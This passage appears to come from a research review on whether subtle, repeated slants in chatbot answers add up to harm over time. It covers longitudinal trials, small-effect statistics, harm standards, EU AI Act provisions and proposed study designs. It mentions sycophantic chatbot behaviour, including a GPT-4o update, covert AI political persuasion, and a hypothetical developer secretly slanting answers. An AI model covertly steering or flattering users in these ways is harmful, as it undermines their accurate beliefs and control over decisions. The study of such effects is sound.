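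People's motivation for using AI a year earlier did predict problematic use. Those who had used AI at all for company or to escape their problems scored about half a point higher than those who hadn't. Using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for most of this link, and how often people used AI accounted for less of it. However, Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only once, at the end. Some people may already have had the problem when they reported their motivation, so the survey can't show that it developed during the year.

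A larger survey also leaves the direction of the effect unclear. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Social chatbot use predicted later loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. It did not predict lower scores on a broader measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected on that measure went on to use chatbots more.

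### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can also study existing users by taking the chatbot away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group.

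The group that gave up AI also reported more social interactions each day, and the difference widened by 0.014 standard deviations a day, or about 0.18 over the two weeks. Participants were assigned to groups at random, and a trend shared by the groups can't explain a widening difference between them. Some participants wrote that they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help instead of asking AI. But they would have known that they had given up AI, and this may have influenced their answers.

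Two weeks after the experiment, the people who had given up AI for longer were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the other group. They also reported using AI less, although the usage records that some participants shared showed no clear difference. The benefit may have lasted on its own, or it may have been renewed because they kept using AI less.

Loneliness fell more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, as one would expect if its effects build up over years. But loneliness did not fall more among people who used ChatGPT more each day, which is hard to explain if the total dose matters. Early users may also differ from later ones in other ways.

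This experiment provides little evidence about the effects of slanted answers. Only 3.2% of the conversations that participants shared concerned relationships or personal reflection, and most people used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. If users take small requests to AI instead of to other people, they could become lonelier even if its answers are balanced.

### Habits that carry over to people

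Gu and colleagues suspect that people carry habits from compliant chatbots into conversations with other people, and they call this "norm leakage". Terse commands work well with a chatbot, since users can't offend it and rarely need to apologise. Flattery from the chatbot makes the habit more rewarding. Gu and colleagues expect more carry-over when talking to a chatbot feels more like talking to a person.

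The best evidence they cite is a set of experiments by Tey and colleagues with 1,261 people. Everyone talked to the same GPT-4 model, but some believed it was a person called Alex. Those who knew it was an AI wrote in a more demanding way and then judged an unrelated person's work more harshly (d = 0.24).

Because the model was the same, the difference must come from what people believed about it. But the judgement came soon after the conversation, and people who thought they were talking to an AI also expressed less positive emotion. A brief change of mood could explain the harsher ratings even if no new habit had formed.

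Gu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how long such effects last. They also suggest that some users may practise patience with chatbots, and that messaging apps already encourage people to be brief. If norm leakage occurs, differences in how people treat others should widen over weeks of use. The longer trials didn't test this directly because they mostly measured how participants felt and how much time they spent with people.

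The table shows the main differences between randomly assigned groups.

| Trial | Duration and dose | Outcome | Did the effect grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks, 12 conversations | Smaller preference for human advice, d = 0.19 | No, it appeared early and persisted |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks, 12 conversations | Feeling understood by the chatbot | Yes, slightly |
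| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks, 20 conversations | Chatbot more engaging by 11 points at first | No, it shrank to 4 points |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks, 20 conversations | Sadder when conversations end, by 6 points on average | Slightly, mostly in the last week |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days, 5 conversations | No effect of personalisation on closeness | No, closeness rose equally in all groups |
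| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks, about 300 messages each | No significant effect on loneliness or dependence | No effect detected |
| Suh and colleagues | 5 weeks, at least 10 minutes a day | No detectable effect on problematic use a year later | Unknown, measured once |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks without AI | More social interactions, by 0.15 standard deviations | Yes, day by day |

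## When a small average change counts as harm

Many of the differences in the chatbot trials were 0.2 standard deviations or smaller, and eight weeks of covert political argument moved views by only 0.034. The fourth premise holds only if a change of this size is big enough to matter, at least to some people, and is a change for the worse by a stated standard.

### Baseball and the case for small effects

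Psychologists who defend small effects often start from baseball. Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, asked how much of the variance in whether a major-league player gets a hit, on a single turn at bat, comes from differences in skill. The average player gets a hit in about 27% of turns, and players' true averages have a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points. The share due to skill is:

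0.025² / (0.27 × 0.73) ≈ 0.003, or about a third of 1%

Abelson put the question to psychologists at Yale who knew baseball and understood variance. The median of their 61 guesses was 25%, about 75 times too high.

They were wrong about a single turn, but skill does matter over a season. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, put a typical season at about 550 turns. Over that many, luck largely averages out, and the same differences in skill account for most of the variance in players' season averages:

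0.000625 / (0.000625 + 0.1965/550) ≈ 0.64

Here 0.000625 is the variance due to skill and 0.1965 is the variance due to luck on one turn.

However, the batter in this calculation may be no more skilled in September than in April. The hits add up because the league records them, so a hit in May still counts at the end of the season. This corresponds to a retention rate of exactly 1 in the formula for weekly shifts. Abelson suggested that the persuasive effects of advertising might accumulate too, but most of the effect of a campaign advertisement fades within about a week.

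Funder and Ozer give an example in which the effect fades every night but the damage still builds up. Someone comes home worn out from a job they dislike, which makes them slightly more likely to lose their temper with their spouse. They recover by morning, but over about two years, or nearly 550 working days, the extra quarrels could harm the marriage.

A chatbot could do harm in the same way. Suppose each evening's advice makes the student slightly more likely to cancel on a friend the next day and has no effect after that. The student's beliefs never shift for long, but the friend remembers the cancellations. The harm would accumulate in the student's circumstances, and a study that measured only beliefs would miss it.

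Funder and Ozer also object to squaring correlations, which is how the cultivation correlation of .107 became "about 1%" of the variance. In their example, a player tosses a 5-cent coin and a 10-cent coin and keeps any that land heads. The 10-cent coin is worth twice as much, and its correlation with the winnings is twice as high (.89 against .45), but squaring the correlations makes it look four times as important. Unsquared, .107 is close to the correlation between taking an antihistamine and getting relief from a runny nose (.11).

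The surveys compared people with different viewing habits, so the .107 figure already includes any accumulation over the years they had been watching. It would therefore be a mistake to treat it as the effect of one evening's television and multiply it by the number of evenings.

### Many hurdles or many people

Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015), in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test*, argue that a statistically small effect can matter to society if it applies to the same person repeatedly or to many people at once. As an example of repetition, suppose members of one group pass each of a series of hurdles, such as performance reviews, 99% of the time, and members of another group pass 98% of the time. After 25 hurdles, the difference in the share who have passed them all is:

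0.99²⁵ − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.778 − 0.603 ≈ 0.174

The gap has grown from 1 percentage point to 17 because a single failure permanently eliminates a person. If people needed to succeed only once, the gap would shrink with each attempt. After two attempts, 99.99% of one group and 99.96% of the other would have succeeded.

Greenwald and colleagues were defending the Implicit Association Test against a meta-analysis that had found it a poor predictor of discrimination. The meta-analysis team replied in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* that the test still predicted discrimination poorly, and in their subtitle they described the effects as "of Unknown Societal Significance".

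A small average effect can matter without repeated exposure if it reaches enough people. Greenwald and colleagues calculate that a message with an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, delivered to a tenth of an evenly divided electorate, would give its candidate a winning margin of about 1.6 percentage points. A widely used chatbot could change an election in this way even if each voter had only one slanted conversation with it.

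### Effects that cancel or wear off

In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues accept that small effects can matter but criticise researchers who assume that theirs do. They looked at 48 citations of *Small Effects*, an article by Götz and colleagues (2021) that defends findings of small effects. In 31 of them, the article was used to justify the importance of an effect, and none of the citing articles discussed any argument against its importance.

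A study measures an effect in one setting, but claims that the effect matters are usually about another. Anvari and colleagues list processes that could make the effect larger in the new setting, such as repetition, and others that could make it smaller. For example, it could shrink if people get used to what causes it, act to counter it, or return to a set point, as their mood often does after good or bad news.

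Both kinds of process can act on the same effect. People sometimes come to behave as others' stereotypes predict, and meeting many people who hold the same stereotype could strengthen this tendency. But people also like others to see them as they see themselves, so they may try to prove the stereotype wrong.

All three weakening processes fit the formula for weekly shifts. Getting used to a slant lowers β, the effect of each unit of dose. Resisting the slant can make β negative, and returning to a set point keeps the retention rate below 1. In the evidence on repetition and persuasion, gains shrink and effects fade, so the baseball calculation is a poor default for chatbots.

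Anvari and colleagues want researchers to name the processes they expect to strengthen an effect, explain why these would outweigh the processes that weaken it, and state the claim in a form that a later study could refute. In *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, Primbs and Pennington (2022) similarly ask for evidence and falsifiable reasoning. For a slanted chatbot, a researcher could predict that the shift after 24 weeks will be at least twice the shift after eight.

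### A small average can hide a large change

Suppose a chatbot's slant affects only 2% of its users, perhaps those with nobody else to ask, and makes each of them more distrustful of other people by 1 standard deviation. The other 98% don't change. The average shift is:

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02

If one chatbot makes 2% of its users more distrustful by one standard deviation and leaves the rest unchanged, and a second makes every user more distrustful by 0.02 standard deviations, the average change is the same. An affected user of the first chatbot who started in the middle would end up more distrustful than 84% of people, but nobody using the second would notice a difference.

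The table assumes that distrust follows a bell curve and that the affected 2% start out no more distrustful than anyone else. The threshold could be the point at which someone stops answering friends' messages.

| | Everyone shifts by 0.02 | 2% of users shift by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Standard deviation afterwards | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Extra people beyond a threshold 2 standard deviations above the starting average, per million users | About 1,100 | About 2,700 |
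| Largest shift in one person | 0.02 | 1 |

The uniform shift also takes some people past the threshold, so it isn't necessarily harmless. But those people were already within 0.02 of it.

Comparing averages can't distinguish the two chatbots, and even detecting the shift this way would take about 39,200 people per group. The spread of answers differs by only 1%, and detecting that difference would take about 83,000 people per group.

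Measuring the same people before and after lets researchers look at each person's change, but one measurement at each end isn't enough. If people's answers at the two times correlate at 0.8, ordinary fluctuation gives the changes a standard deviation of about 0.63, where 1 is the standard deviation of the answers themselves. Nearly 6% of people would then become more distrustful by at least 1 even without any slant. Averaging ten measurements at each end would reduce the 0.63 to 0.2, provided the fluctuations are independent, so a shift of 1 would stand out in an individual's results.

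Researchers can also limit the study to the kinds of users they expect to be harmed. If the affected 2% all belong to an identifiable tenth of users, the average shift within that tenth is 0.2, and about 400 people per group would be enough to detect it.

Research on media gives some reason to expect such differences between people, though most of it compares groups. In the 1979 television survey, the adjusted link between viewing and beliefs about crime held among poorer city residents but not richer ones. In the four-week trial of friendly and unfriendly chatbots, friendliness had no detectable average effect on emotional health, but it made a possible sign of dependence slightly more common.

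Teaching students that they can improve their abilities raises their grades by about 0.1 points on average, on a four-point scale. Funder and Ozer cite Andrew Gelman's observation that this average could reflect a gain of a full point for one student in ten and no gain for the rest. Anvari and colleagues describe a large trial in which the effect was greater among at-risk students from lower-performing schools.

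An average change of 0.02 could come from the same small shift in everyone, a large change in a few people, or harm to some users nearly offset by benefits to others, so not every tiny average conceals a serious harm. Anyone who suspects a concentrated harm should say, before looking at the results, which users they expect it to affect.

### Four standards of harm

Good advice also changes minds, so a change must do more than that to count as harm. It could make beliefs less accurate, take away people's control over what they believe, lower their wellbeing, or lead to unfair treatment of a group. The same change can be harmful by one of these standards and not by another.

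In a hypothetical case, many people overestimate how common violent crime is, and a developer secretly has its chatbot mention low crime rates slightly more often whenever travel or evening plans come up. After six months, users' estimates are closer to the official figures.

By the standard of accuracy, the users are better off. Other people can check accuracy, but this standard doesn't cover every question. No official figure shows whether engineering is worth it for this student. A series of accurate answers can also leave a user with an inaccurate belief. If the student's chatbot often mentioned people who were glad they had changed course but rarely those who regretted it, the student could overestimate the chance of being glad. An evaluator would have to check the student's estimate as well as the chatbot's answers.

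The standard of control leads to the opposite conclusion about the crime chatbot. The developer chose the direction and hid it, so users had no chance to question the developer's motives or look for other evidence. But a chatbot has to put some reason first, and if every unnoticed influence counted as a loss of control, no answer would be acceptable. A more practical test is whether users would object if they knew about the influence. The student, for example, could see a tally showing that all 360 answers began with the reasons for leaving. However, people may approve of the slant because it has already shifted their views, so it would be better to ask similar people who haven't used the chatbot.

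Being less afraid of crime probably improves people's wellbeing, unless they stop taking sensible precautions. But if the same chatbot secretly moved smokers towards an accurate view of their cancer risk, it might make them more anxious, at least until they quit. The result depends on when researchers measure it, since the student might feel relieved in March and regret the decision five years later.

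The standard of fairness also covers people who never use the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot corrected exaggerated fears about some neighbourhoods but not others. Every belief it changed would become more accurate, but visitors and employers might increasingly avoid the neighbourhoods it left out.

For unfair treatment, American courts have long used a numerical guideline called the four-fifths rule. If members of a protected group receive a favourable outcome less than 80% as often as a comparison group, courts can treat this as a sign of possible illegal discrimination. If two groups of applicants had the interview rates from the experiment with AI-generated faces, 72.5% and 77.4%, the ratio would be about 94%, comfortably within the rule. But if applicants had to pass four stages with that gap at each, it would fall to:

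(72.5 / 77.4)⁴ ≈ 0.77

An evaluator has to choose the standard before running a study, because each one requires different measurements.

### DeliberationBench

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, look for a standard that people can accept without agreeing on which opinions are right. They use deliberative polls, in which researchers survey a random sample of citizens, then give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and take the survey again. Hewitt and colleagues argue that opinion changes after this process are likely to reflect better information and reasons that people accept for themselves. They consider similar changes after conversations with an AI to be initial evidence that the AI's influence is benign.

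Researchers took 65 policy proposals on subjects including taxes, voting, energy and chatbots from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They randomly assigned each of 4,088 Americans to one of six models. About three-quarters discussed their assigned policy topic, for an average of ten minutes, and the rest talked about travel.

Proposals that gained more support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain more after the AI conversations about policy, but not after the conversations about travel. The models' effects on opinion did not differ significantly overall, even though participants rated some models as much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

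The spread of opinions was less reassuring. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 in the deliberative polls but rose by about 0.1 after the AI conversations, although the rise did not differ significantly from the control group's. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 in the polls, but not after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible explanation but did not test it. Similar average shifts can therefore hide differences in how individuals moved.

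Hewitt and colleagues describe their benchmark as procedural, meaning that it evaluates how views change rather than which views people end up with. But it compares only the resulting shifts, not the process behind them, so the covert crime chatbot could pass if people who deliberated about crime also came to think it less common. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that similar shifts don't imply similar mechanisms, and they advise against training models to match the polls.

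They also point out that someone has to choose the briefing materials, and that a chatbot could sometimes inform people better than a poll does. So a mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove harm. The benchmark can't assess the student's case because nobody has held a deliberative poll on whether that student should leave engineering.

### Accumulated harm in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, set out the conditions in Article 5(1)(a):

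- Someone puts an AI system on the market, into service or into use.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They do so by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", which leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

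All four conditions must hold. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

*Recital 29* of the EU AI Act includes "harms that may be accumulated over time" among the significant harms, but Article 5(1)(a) doesn't mention accumulation. Recitals are part of the Act's introductory text. They help courts interpret the articles but can't create a ban by themselves. In its guidelines, the European Commission adds that psychological harms may accumulate over time and may not be immediately obvious.

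These passages mention accumulated harm but not accumulated influence. The Commission interprets material distortion as a substantial impact on behaviour "rather than a minor influence", and each of the chatbot's 360 answers to the student has only a minor influence. If a regulator assessed the answers separately, the chatbot would be lawful however much harm followed. But the article concerns a system that uses a technique, so a regulator could treat the consistent slant as one technique and assess its total effect on the decision to leave engineering. The wording seems to allow this, though the Commission also wants the bans interpreted narrowly because they carry the highest fines.

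A developer doesn't have to intend the manipulation. The Commission notes that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or human feedback. It exempts incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions against likely significant harm. Accuracy isn't a complete defence, because under the consumer law the Commission draws on, accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision.

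In terms of the four standards, the ban requires both a loss of control and significant harm, which can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The covert crime chatbot would probably be lawful under this article, because becoming better informed and less afraid is not a significant harm. Harm to other people also counts, so the ban could cover a system that manipulated managers into treating a group of applicants unfairly, if this significantly harmed those applicants.

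When a system affects a group, regulators should normally consider how a technique would affect an average member of the targeted group. By that test, a chatbot that seriously harmed 2% of its users might escape the ban. But the Commission allows regulators to consider specific individuals too, for example when the manipulation is personalised or the harm falls on vulnerable people.

One of the Commission's examples is a wellbeing chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and encourages dangerous habits, such as excessive exercise without rest or water. The ban applies if the provider could reasonably expect certain users to follow the advice and suffer significant harm, and took no appropriate precautions. But a reviewer could reject that advice the first time the chatbot gave it, so the example doesn't show how a regulator would treat answers that are each acceptable but together harm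 a few users.

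## Study designs that can detect a cumulative effect

According to the fifth premise, studies over time can reveal a cumulative harm that tests of single answers cannot. But many such studies can show only that a slanted chatbot changed people, not that the change accumulated. Suppose researchers compare a slanted chatbot with a balanced one for 12 weeks and find a difference of 0.18 standard deviations. The difference may have grown every week, or it may have reached its full size within days because the effect of each exposure fades quickly or because the total effect has a ceiling.

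Researchers can separate these possibilities by running the study to week 24 and switching some people's chatbot halfway. They randomly assign people to use the slanted version for all 24 weeks, the first 12 only, the last 12 only, or never. People use the balanced version the rest of the time. The table applies the formula for weekly shifts to four cases, all of which give 0.18 at week 12. The figures are differences from the group that never uses the slanted version.

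| How the effect behaves | First 12 weeks only, at week 24 | Last 12 weeks only, at week 24 | All 24 weeks, at week 24 | All 24 weeks, at week 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% fades each week | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Nothing fades | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 70% fades each week | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| It soon reaches a ceiling and lasts | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The effect has accumulated if people who got the slant for 24 weeks have shifted further than people who got it for only the last 12, as in the first two rows. Both groups' last exposures are equally recent, so recency can't explain the difference, as it could when Kirk and colleagues compared one conversation with twenty.

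The measurement at week 36, 12 weeks after exposure stops, shows how long the effect lasts. A simpler trial without the switching groups needs this measurement, because the last two rows look identical until people stop getting slanted answers. People who switch to a balanced chatbot at week 12 may lose their shift partly because the new answers correct it, so their results could make forgetting look faster than it is.

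### Doses and comparison groups

Researchers also have to assign the dose at random, because people who choose to use a chatbot heavily differ from those who don't. Hours of use are a poor measure of dose. Ru (2026), in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, points out that two people can each use an AI ten times, one to polish sentences and the other to produce the core of an argument. To measure exposure to a slant, it is better to count the slanted answers each person receives.

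A trial could put the slant in none, half or all of the relevant answers. If slanting half of them has nearly the same effect as slanting all of them, the extra exposures add little. A trial with only two levels could be misleading, since in Kirk and colleagues' trial moderate friendliness sometimes had more effect than extreme friendliness.

A study of the slanted chatbot needs two comparison groups, one that uses a balanced chatbot and one that uses none. Suppose distrust of other people rises by 0.15 standard deviations with the slanted chatbot, 0.10 with the balanced one and 0.04 with no chatbot. The slant accounts for 0.05 of the rise, the use of any chatbot for 0.06, and something else, such as the time of year, for the remaining 0.04. Researchers who had only the no-chatbot group for comparison would attribute 0.11 to the slant, more than twice its real effect.

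Researchers also need several measurements during the study to tell a steadily growing effect from a shift in the first week. Answering the same questions every month may change people's answers. A small extra group that answers only at the start and end would show whether it does.

### What each design can establish

Mitchell and colleagues compare randomised trials, field studies and simulated users, and recommend combining them because each has different limits. The table starts from their comparison and adds three designs for when a full trial isn't possible.

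| Design | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Whether a slant caused a change | Usually lasts only weeks, and participants know that researchers are watching |
| Random encouragement to use a chatbot | The effect of heavier use on people who respond to the encouragement | Needs many more people, and doesn't isolate a slant |
| Panel survey | Whether a change in someone's use comes before a change in their beliefs | A third event may cause both |
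| Holding back an update | The effect of the update on ordinary users over months | An update changes many things at once |
| Donated or company logs | How many slanted answers people really get | No control group |
| Simulated users | Which slants deserve a trial with people | May not respond as people do |

Researchers can't make people use a chatbot for months, but they can encourage a random half of them with reminders or a free subscription. Suppose this raises the share of daily users from 30% to 50%, and daily use makes a person lonelier by 0.20 standard deviations. Only a fifth of the encouraged group changed their habits, so the average difference between the groups is 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04. Dividing 0.04 by the 0.20 increase in the share of daily users recovers the effect of daily use, 0.20. This works only if the encouragement affects loneliness only through chatbot use, but a friendly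 weekly reminder might cheer someone up by itself. To study a slant in the chatbot's answers, researchers would also have to randomise which version people use.

A panel survey puts the same questions to the same people every few months and leaves their habits alone. Analysts can split each person's chatbot use into two parts:

use in a given month = the person's own average + that month's difference from the average

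If a student usually has 10 conversations a week but had 20 a week in March, the difference for March is +10. The analysts then test whether people's trust in others drops after months when they used the AI more than they usually do. A stable trait such as shyness can't explain such a drop, because it affects the person's average and not the monthly differences. A failed exam in March could, since it might lead to both more conversations and less trust.

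Separating change within a person from differences between people can also hide a cumulative effect. Someone who has had 20 conversations every week for three years never departs from their own average, so any cumulative effect on them will look like a stable difference from other people.

A developer that releases an update can keep a random group of users on the old version for several months. This combines random assignment with ordinary use, because nobody has to keep appointments or discuss set topics. But the developer has to measure how users change as well as whether they like the answers. Of these two, OpenAI measured only whether users liked the answers when it tested its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

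Logs are most useful for measuring the dose. Companies keep most logs private, but Mitchell and colleagues note that more people are publishing their conversations or donating anonymised copies to researchers. Logs are less useful for judging the user's state of mind. Morrin (2026) writes in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that two people can use similar language in very different mental states, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least.

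Morrin would ask users a few questions after a conversation, such as how certain they feel, whether they would consider counterevidence and how strong an urge they feel to continue. Morrin also wants people to be able to donate transcripts and consent to having them linked to their health records, including hospital admissions and changes of medication. Researchers could then estimate how common a harm is instead of relying on individual cases. The records would need strict protection, especially since people tend to reveal more in free text than they expected when they consented.

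### Simulated users

A simulated user could get six months' worth of slanted answers in a day without anyone being harmed. But the results would be evidence about cumulative effects only if the simulated user reacted to repetition as people do.

Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák tested this with four language models in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure* (2026). They told each model to act as a social media user and showed it five feeds of four posts each. One statement appeared in every feed. The model then rated that statement and three new ones on a seven-point scale. The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated repeated statements than new ones.

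| Model playing the user | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues consider Gemma the closest to people, because repetition raised its truth ratings more than its other ratings. Qwen rated repeated statements higher on everything, and GPT-5-nano showed no significant effect on truth. Whether a researcher concludes that repetition strengthens belief might therefore depend on which model simulates the student. All four models are small, so larger ones may behave differently.

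The other posts in the feed also accounted for about 25% of the variance in the ratings, while repetition, the type of rating and the choice of model together accounted for about 6%. When Bouleimen and colleagues repeated a run with the same posts, the ratings were practically identical, even at a high temperature, so running one simulated student a thousand times is not equivalent to sampling a thousand students.

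The experiment also concerns only the effect of each exposure (β), not the retention rate (ρ). The models still had all five feeds in their context when they gave their ratings, whereas people forget between one week and the next. Researchers couldn't learn the retention rate from a longer simulation either, because the programmer decides what the simulated user remembers each week.

Mitchell and colleagues report that most simulations cover only a few sessions and become less realistic as they get longer. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) attempts a much longer simulation, of ten people over 60 days with six periods a day. Its program records each person's goals, plans, knowledge and relationships, and updates them after every action. About 22% of the actions were near-duplicates, compared with 61% to 74% for four simpler methods in which a model wrote out the days directly.

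The model tended to choose favourable outcomes, so Gong and colleagues had the program generate several possible outcomes and pick one at random. Without the random choice, the share of actions that did not go as planned fell from 49% to 19%. A student simulated without it might do well in engineering and never have a reason to ask about leaving.

Gong and colleagues ran each method only once, and they state that their scores measure coherence within the simulated world, not resemblance to real people. A more coherent life isn't always more realistic. When they stopped the simulated people from forming new goals, the consistency score rose, even though those simulated people soon had no active project 30% of the time.

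Researchers can still use simulated users to rehearse an analysis before anyone is exposed.

### How many people a trial needs

For a comparison of two equal groups, with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the number of people per group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r²) / d² = 15.68 × (1 − r²) / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between people's answers before and after the exposure. If researchers take no measurement beforehand, r is zero. A good baseline reduces the number because it accounts for much of how people differed before the trial.

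| Effect to detect | No baseline | Baseline with r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | About 390 | About 140 |
| 0.10 | About 1,570 | About 560 |
| 0.034 | About 13,600 | About 4,900 |

The first effect is the size of the drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found with an agreeable chatbot. The last is the shift that Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found after eight weeks of covert political persuasion. If their three groups were equal in size, they would have needed nearly five times as many people per group to detect that shift reliably, even with a baseline correlation of 0.8.

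Showing that an effect accumulates usually takes more people than showing that it exists. In the first row of the switching table, 24 weeks of slant produce a shift of 0.28, which a study with the same baseline could detect with about 70 people per group. But the evidence of accumulation is the difference of 0.10 between the shift from all 24 weeks of slant and the shift from only the last 12, and detecting that takes about 560 people per group.

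A correlation of 0.8 may also be optimistic for a long trial, because people's answers drift over six months for many reasons. With a correlation of 0.6, detecting an effect of 0.10 takes about 1,000 people per group.

Encouragement designs need even larger samples because only some people respond to the encouragement. In the example above, an effect of 0.20 shrinks to 0.04 on average, and detecting that without a baseline would take 9,800 people per group.

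### Drop-out, observation and changing models

In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, 91% of the people who started reached the final session, and drop-out didn't differ by condition. The researchers paid participants £12 an hour, with bonuses for finishing each week, and allowed them to miss one session a week. If a longer trial lost people at the same rate every four weeks, about 58% would remain after 24 weeks. To finish with 1,000 people in a group, researchers would have to recruit about 1,750.

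Drop-out can also bias the result, even when every group loses the same number of people. Suppose a chatbot's slant makes 10% of its users more distrustful by 1 standard deviation and leaves the rest unchanged. The average shift is then 0.10 standard deviations, but if those users stop answering surveys, the remaining users show no shift. Researchers should therefore offer everyone the final survey, including people who have stopped using the chatbot, and analyse people in the groups they started in.

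People may also use a chatbot differently when they know that researchers are recording their conversations. They might avoid asking about a friend, for example. Random assignment keeps the comparison between groups fair, but if everyone asks fewer personal questions, everyone gets a smaller dose and the trial will underestimate the effect. Researchers can help prevent this by letting participants ask their own questions whenever they like, and by mixing the important survey questions with unrelated ones so that it's harder to guess what the trial is about.

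A company may change or withdraw its model during a trial. Kirk and colleagues avoided this by using Llama-3.1-70B, which anyone can download and keep, but it is much smaller than the leading commercial models. Researchers who need a commercial model can repeat their audit of its answers monthly. If they have to replace the model, they should replace it for every group on the same day so that the change isn't mistaken for an effect of the slant.

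### Exposing people without telling them

If participants know the exact slant, they may resist it, and the trial will no longer resemble ordinary use. Researchers can still admit that they are withholding something by telling participants that some versions of the chatbot may be biased and that a full explanation will follow. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend dynamic consent, which lets participants change what they have agreed to during the study.

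Kirk and colleagues gave participants a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. Participants used it only for technical problems. Such a button is a sensible precaution, but it works only if people notice the harm, and they probably wouldn't notice a mild slant. A long trial also needs an independent group that checks the results as they come in and can stop the trial if a measure passes a limit set in advance.

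Explaining the study to participants at the end may undo some of the effect. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Belief rose, but later corrections reversed the increase. Correcting a slant could be harder because the chatbot has made no false claim to retract. The explanation would also come too late for a student who had already left engineering.

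Researchers would often do better to remove a slant than to add one. If a chatbot on the market is already slanted, they can give a random group of its users a balanced version, and nobody gets more of the slant than they would have anyway. With long-standing users, such a trial measures how well people recover from past exposure. To measure how an effect builds up, researchers would need people who have just started using the product.

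### A protocol for one slant

Researchers could apply the whole process to the slant in the student's case, where the chatbot puts the reasons for leaving first. They would begin by collecting 500 questions from donated conversations in which students were deciding whether to stay with a course, a club or a friendship. They would put each question to the chatbot, both in a fresh conversation and after a realistic history, and count how often the reasons for leaving come first. With 500 questions, they could reliably detect a slant if those reasons came first at least about 56% of the time. The donated conversations would also show how often students ask such questions. If the chatbot is balanced, or if the question comes up only twice a year, a trial isn't worth running.

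The study also needs a standard of harm, and accuracy is the easiest to check here. Researchers ask students to estimate their chance of passing the year, then compare the estimates with the pass rate of earlier students who had similar marks. The slant does harm by this standard if it makes students too pessimistic. With students' consent, researchers could also use university records to see who left.

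The trial has six groups:

- Four groups get the slant for all 24 weeks, for the first 12, for the last 12 or never.
- A fifth gets it in a random half of the relevant answers for all 24 weeks.
- A sixth has no chatbot.

Students answer surveys at the start, every four weeks until week 24, and at week 36. Keeping the sixth group away from chatbots for six months would be difficult, and students in the other groups may also use a second chatbot. The researchers would need to record this outside use because it reduces the differences between groups.

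With 1,750 recruits per group, the trial needs 10,500 students. At the hourly rate Kirk and colleagues paid, eight surveys of 15 minutes each would cost about £250,000 if everyone finished, and more if the researchers also paid the students to chat.

Before the trial starts, the researchers register a prediction. At week 24, students who have had the slant throughout will be more pessimistic than those who have had it for only the last 12 weeks, by at least 0.10 standard deviations. With 1,000 students left in each group and a baseline correlation of 0.6, the margin of error is about ±0.07, which leads to the following rules:

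- **Above 0.07:** the result supports accumulation, because the margin of error excludes zero.
- **Below 0.03:** the result counts against accumulation at the predicted rate, because the margin of error excludes 0.10.
- **From 0.03 to 0.07:** the trial can't settle the question.

The slant could still be harmful even if the result were below 0.03. Both slanted groups might be 0.18 more pessimistic than the balanced group, which would be a real effect that doesn't build up. Such a result also wouldn't rule out much slower accumulation, but anyone who still believed in it would have to say how slow it is and run a larger trial.

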